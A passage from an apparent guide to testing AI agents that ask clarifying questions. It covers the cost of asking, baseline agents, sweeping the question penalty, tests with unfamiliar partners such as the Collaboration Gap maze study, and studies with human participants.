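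According to the survey by Mirsky and colleagues, methods that sort teammates into types typically assume that a teammate's type never changes. One exception, ConvCPD, records the likelihoods of the types over time in an image-like form and trains a neural network to detect when they change. It can detect a teammate's switch to a type that the learner had already ruled out.

### The question has the wrong price

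An agent that misjudges how many steps a question takes asks too much or too little. Suppose an answer saves 2 steps. If asking takes 3 steps but the agent assumes 1, it asks and loses a step. If asking takes 1 step but the agent assumes 3, it doesn't ask and misses a saving of 1 step. As long as the agent correctly estimates how many steps an answer saves, a wrong decision about a single question can't lose more steps than the agent's error about how many the question takes. A small error therefore does little harm unless the agent asks very often.

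A more serious fault is to ignore the penalty for asking. Pathak and Krishna told six open vision-language models that each question carried a penalty of 1, 3, 6 or 10. The models diagnosed dropped objects correctly only about a third of the time, so they should have asked at the two lower penalties and acted without asking at the two higher ones. Three of them asked in every episode at every penalty. Another asked in only 19–29% of episodes, even when the penalty was low.

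Telling a model when to ask didn't fix this. One model always stated a confidence of 100 when diagnosing dropped objects, even when it answered that the cause could not be determined. When told to ask only if its chance of being right was below the threshold, it asked in just 11% of episodes. Pathak and Krishna recommend basing the decision on measured accuracy and stated costs instead of the model's confidence.

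### Compare the agent with simpler ones

Comparing a querying agent with four simple agents shows where it gains or loses. All five agents should play the same episodes with the same random draws.

| Comparison agent | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|
| Never asks | Whether the questions help at all |
| Asks at once | Whether the agent gains by watching first |
| Asks at random, equally often | Whether it chooses its moments and questions well |
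| Knows the goal from the start | How much it could still gain |

In published tests in the tool fetching domain, the agent that never asks is sometimes hard to beat, even though it usually waits when unsure. Waiting is a poor choice when a wrong guess wastes little, so the tester should let this agent guess when guessing is better.

Pathak and Krishna add a demanding baseline agent that either always asks or never asks, whichever scores better given the penalty for asking and the measured accuracy. An agent that can't beat this fixed rule gains nothing by deciding case by case. They also include an agent that asks only when its own diagnosis is wrong. No real agent could do this, but it shows how much an agent could gain by knowing exactly when it is wrong. Using confidence to choose when to ask closed at most 8% of the gap between these two agents for four of the five models they report,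 and 56% for the fifth.

If the learner has another source of information, the tester should include an agent that uses it. Pathak and Krishna let the robot read its force sensors with a penalty of 0.5. When the penalty for asking a question was 6 or more, reading the sensors was the best policy for four of the six models.

### Report costs and questions together

The main result is the marginal cost, but readers also need the number of questions asked. Suppose agent 1 asks four questions per episode and never waits, while agent 2 asks one and waits three steps. If each question counts as one step, both agents have a marginal cost of 4. If each counts as three steps, agent 1's marginal cost rises to 12 and agent 2's to 6. If each counts as half a step, agent 1's is 2 and agent 2's is 3.5. Knowing the number of questions lets a reader who disagrees with the tester's value for a question estimate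 the effect of a different one.

An average can also hide rare but severe failures, so the tester should report the longest episodes, where the agent was often certain and wrong. It helps to record how often an answer changed the agent's next action. If answers rarely change it, the agent is probably asking about the wrong things.

The timing of the questions also matters. *PACT* (2026), which studies robots that assist a person over a series of tasks, plots questions about the person's intent separately from questions about the task. The plots show that an assistant prompted with a few examples often kept asking about the task at a high rate, especially when the scene or the partner changed.

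### Sweep the price

The tester should then repeat the comparison at several prices, including zero and one too high for any question to be worthwhile. There are three things to check:

1. At a price of zero, the agent should do no worse on average than one that never asks. If it does worse, its model of the teammate or its way of planning is faulty.
2. At the highest price, it should ask nothing and match the agent that never asks.
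3. In between, the number of questions should not rise with the price.

The third check holds for an agent that plans optimally, because it minimises its other penalties plus the penalty per question times the number of questions. Raising the penalty per question can therefore only favour plans with fewer questions. Testing a range of values for this penalty also separates two faults that look alike at a single value. An agent with the wrong penalty asks less as the penalty rises but starts or stops asking at the wrong point, while an agent that ignores the penalty asks equally often throughout.

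### Use teammates that played no part in the design

A test in which the teammate follows the learner's own model gives little evidence of how the learner will do with other teammates. The tester should vary one assumption at a time: how the teammate chooses among shortest routes, how often it takes a wrong step, how often it answers wrongly or dismisses a question (as REVOIR's inattentive user did), and whether it changes its goal or has one that isn't on the list. Raising each error rate in stages shows the rate at which asking stops being worthwhile.

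The number of questions should also depend on the partner. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) used two speakers, Pragmatic Pia and Literal Lisa, who differed in how reliably a listener could fill in missing details from context. GPT-5.1 asked almost no questions. Gemini asked both speakers almost equally often, and Claude asked Lisa only slightly more often than Pia. Human participants asked Lisa more often than Pia, even though nobody answered their questions.

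*The Collaboration Gap* shows why the partner matters when agents talk freely. The researchers tested 32 language models from 2024 and 2025 on six-by-six mazes. Two agents each received a map with about half the squares hidden, and together the maps showed the whole maze. The agents had up to 50 turns to talk however they liked, and they had to agree on every move. The main score was the share of the shortest path that they completed.

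As a control, each model also solved the mazes alone with both half-maps. Nearly all the models did significantly worse when they had to work with a copy of themselves, so the loss came from working together, not from the maze. Mixed pairs gave these results:

| First speaker | Second speaker | Average score | Mazes solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | o3 | 0.88 | 66% |
| o3 | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.77 | 52% |
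| GPT-4.1 mini | o3 | 0.62 | 31% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.39 | 1% |

The first speaker had a large effect because the second tended to copy its way of communicating. In one example, o3 opened by defining coordinates, describing its map and asking for the missing squares, while GPT-4.1 mini explained only what the symbols meant. The result improved substantially even when o3 wrote just the first message and the weaker model then took over.

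A truthful answer can mislead if the two agents use terms differently. In one conversation between two copies of Grok 3, one gave the row first and the other gave the column first. If a fetcher asks such a partner "Is your station at (1, 2)?", the partner may answer truthfully about the cell the fetcher calls (2, 1). Defining the terms in the first message prevents this and takes only a few words.

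Testing an agent with copies of itself can't replace testing it with unfamiliar partners, because the results can overstate or understate how well it works with them. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.48 with a copy of itself, but 0.90 when Grok 3 mini spoke first. Copies were also less likely to disagree with each other.

The benchmark is a limited test of querying. Both agents knew they were trying to reach the end of the maze, so neither had a hidden goal to ask about. Their instructions also told them to hurry, which may have discouraged careful explanations. Newer models may do better. GPT-5, the strongest in the study, already scored 0.99 with a copy of itself.

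### Finish with real people

The last stage of testing needs human participants, and the instructions they receive affect the result. In the study by Suriadinata and colleagues, one added instruction made participants reveal their goals earlier. If hospital staff won't receive such an instruction, test participants shouldn't either.

People should also judge the agent's questions. After each conversation, Zhou and colleagues asked participants whether the agent had asked a suitable number of questions and how much effort the answers took. Simulated users are poor substitutes because they rate conversations too favourably, and GPT-5.1's overall ratings were too high by 18% of the scale. The benchmark's automatic measure of success was only weakly related to people's ratings. Three separate groups did the same tasks, so the researchers could see how much the results varied between groups. Seshadri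 and colleagues recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, which helped show that simulated users represent some groups worse than others.

Sessions with people also supply the error rates that the agent's model needs. In the toolbox example, if asking a question counts as one step, "Is it c?" breaks even when 10% of answers are wrong. If 20 of 200 recorded answers are wrong, the true rate is probably between 6% and 14%, so asking could do anything from saving 0.4 steps to wasting 0.4 steps on balance.
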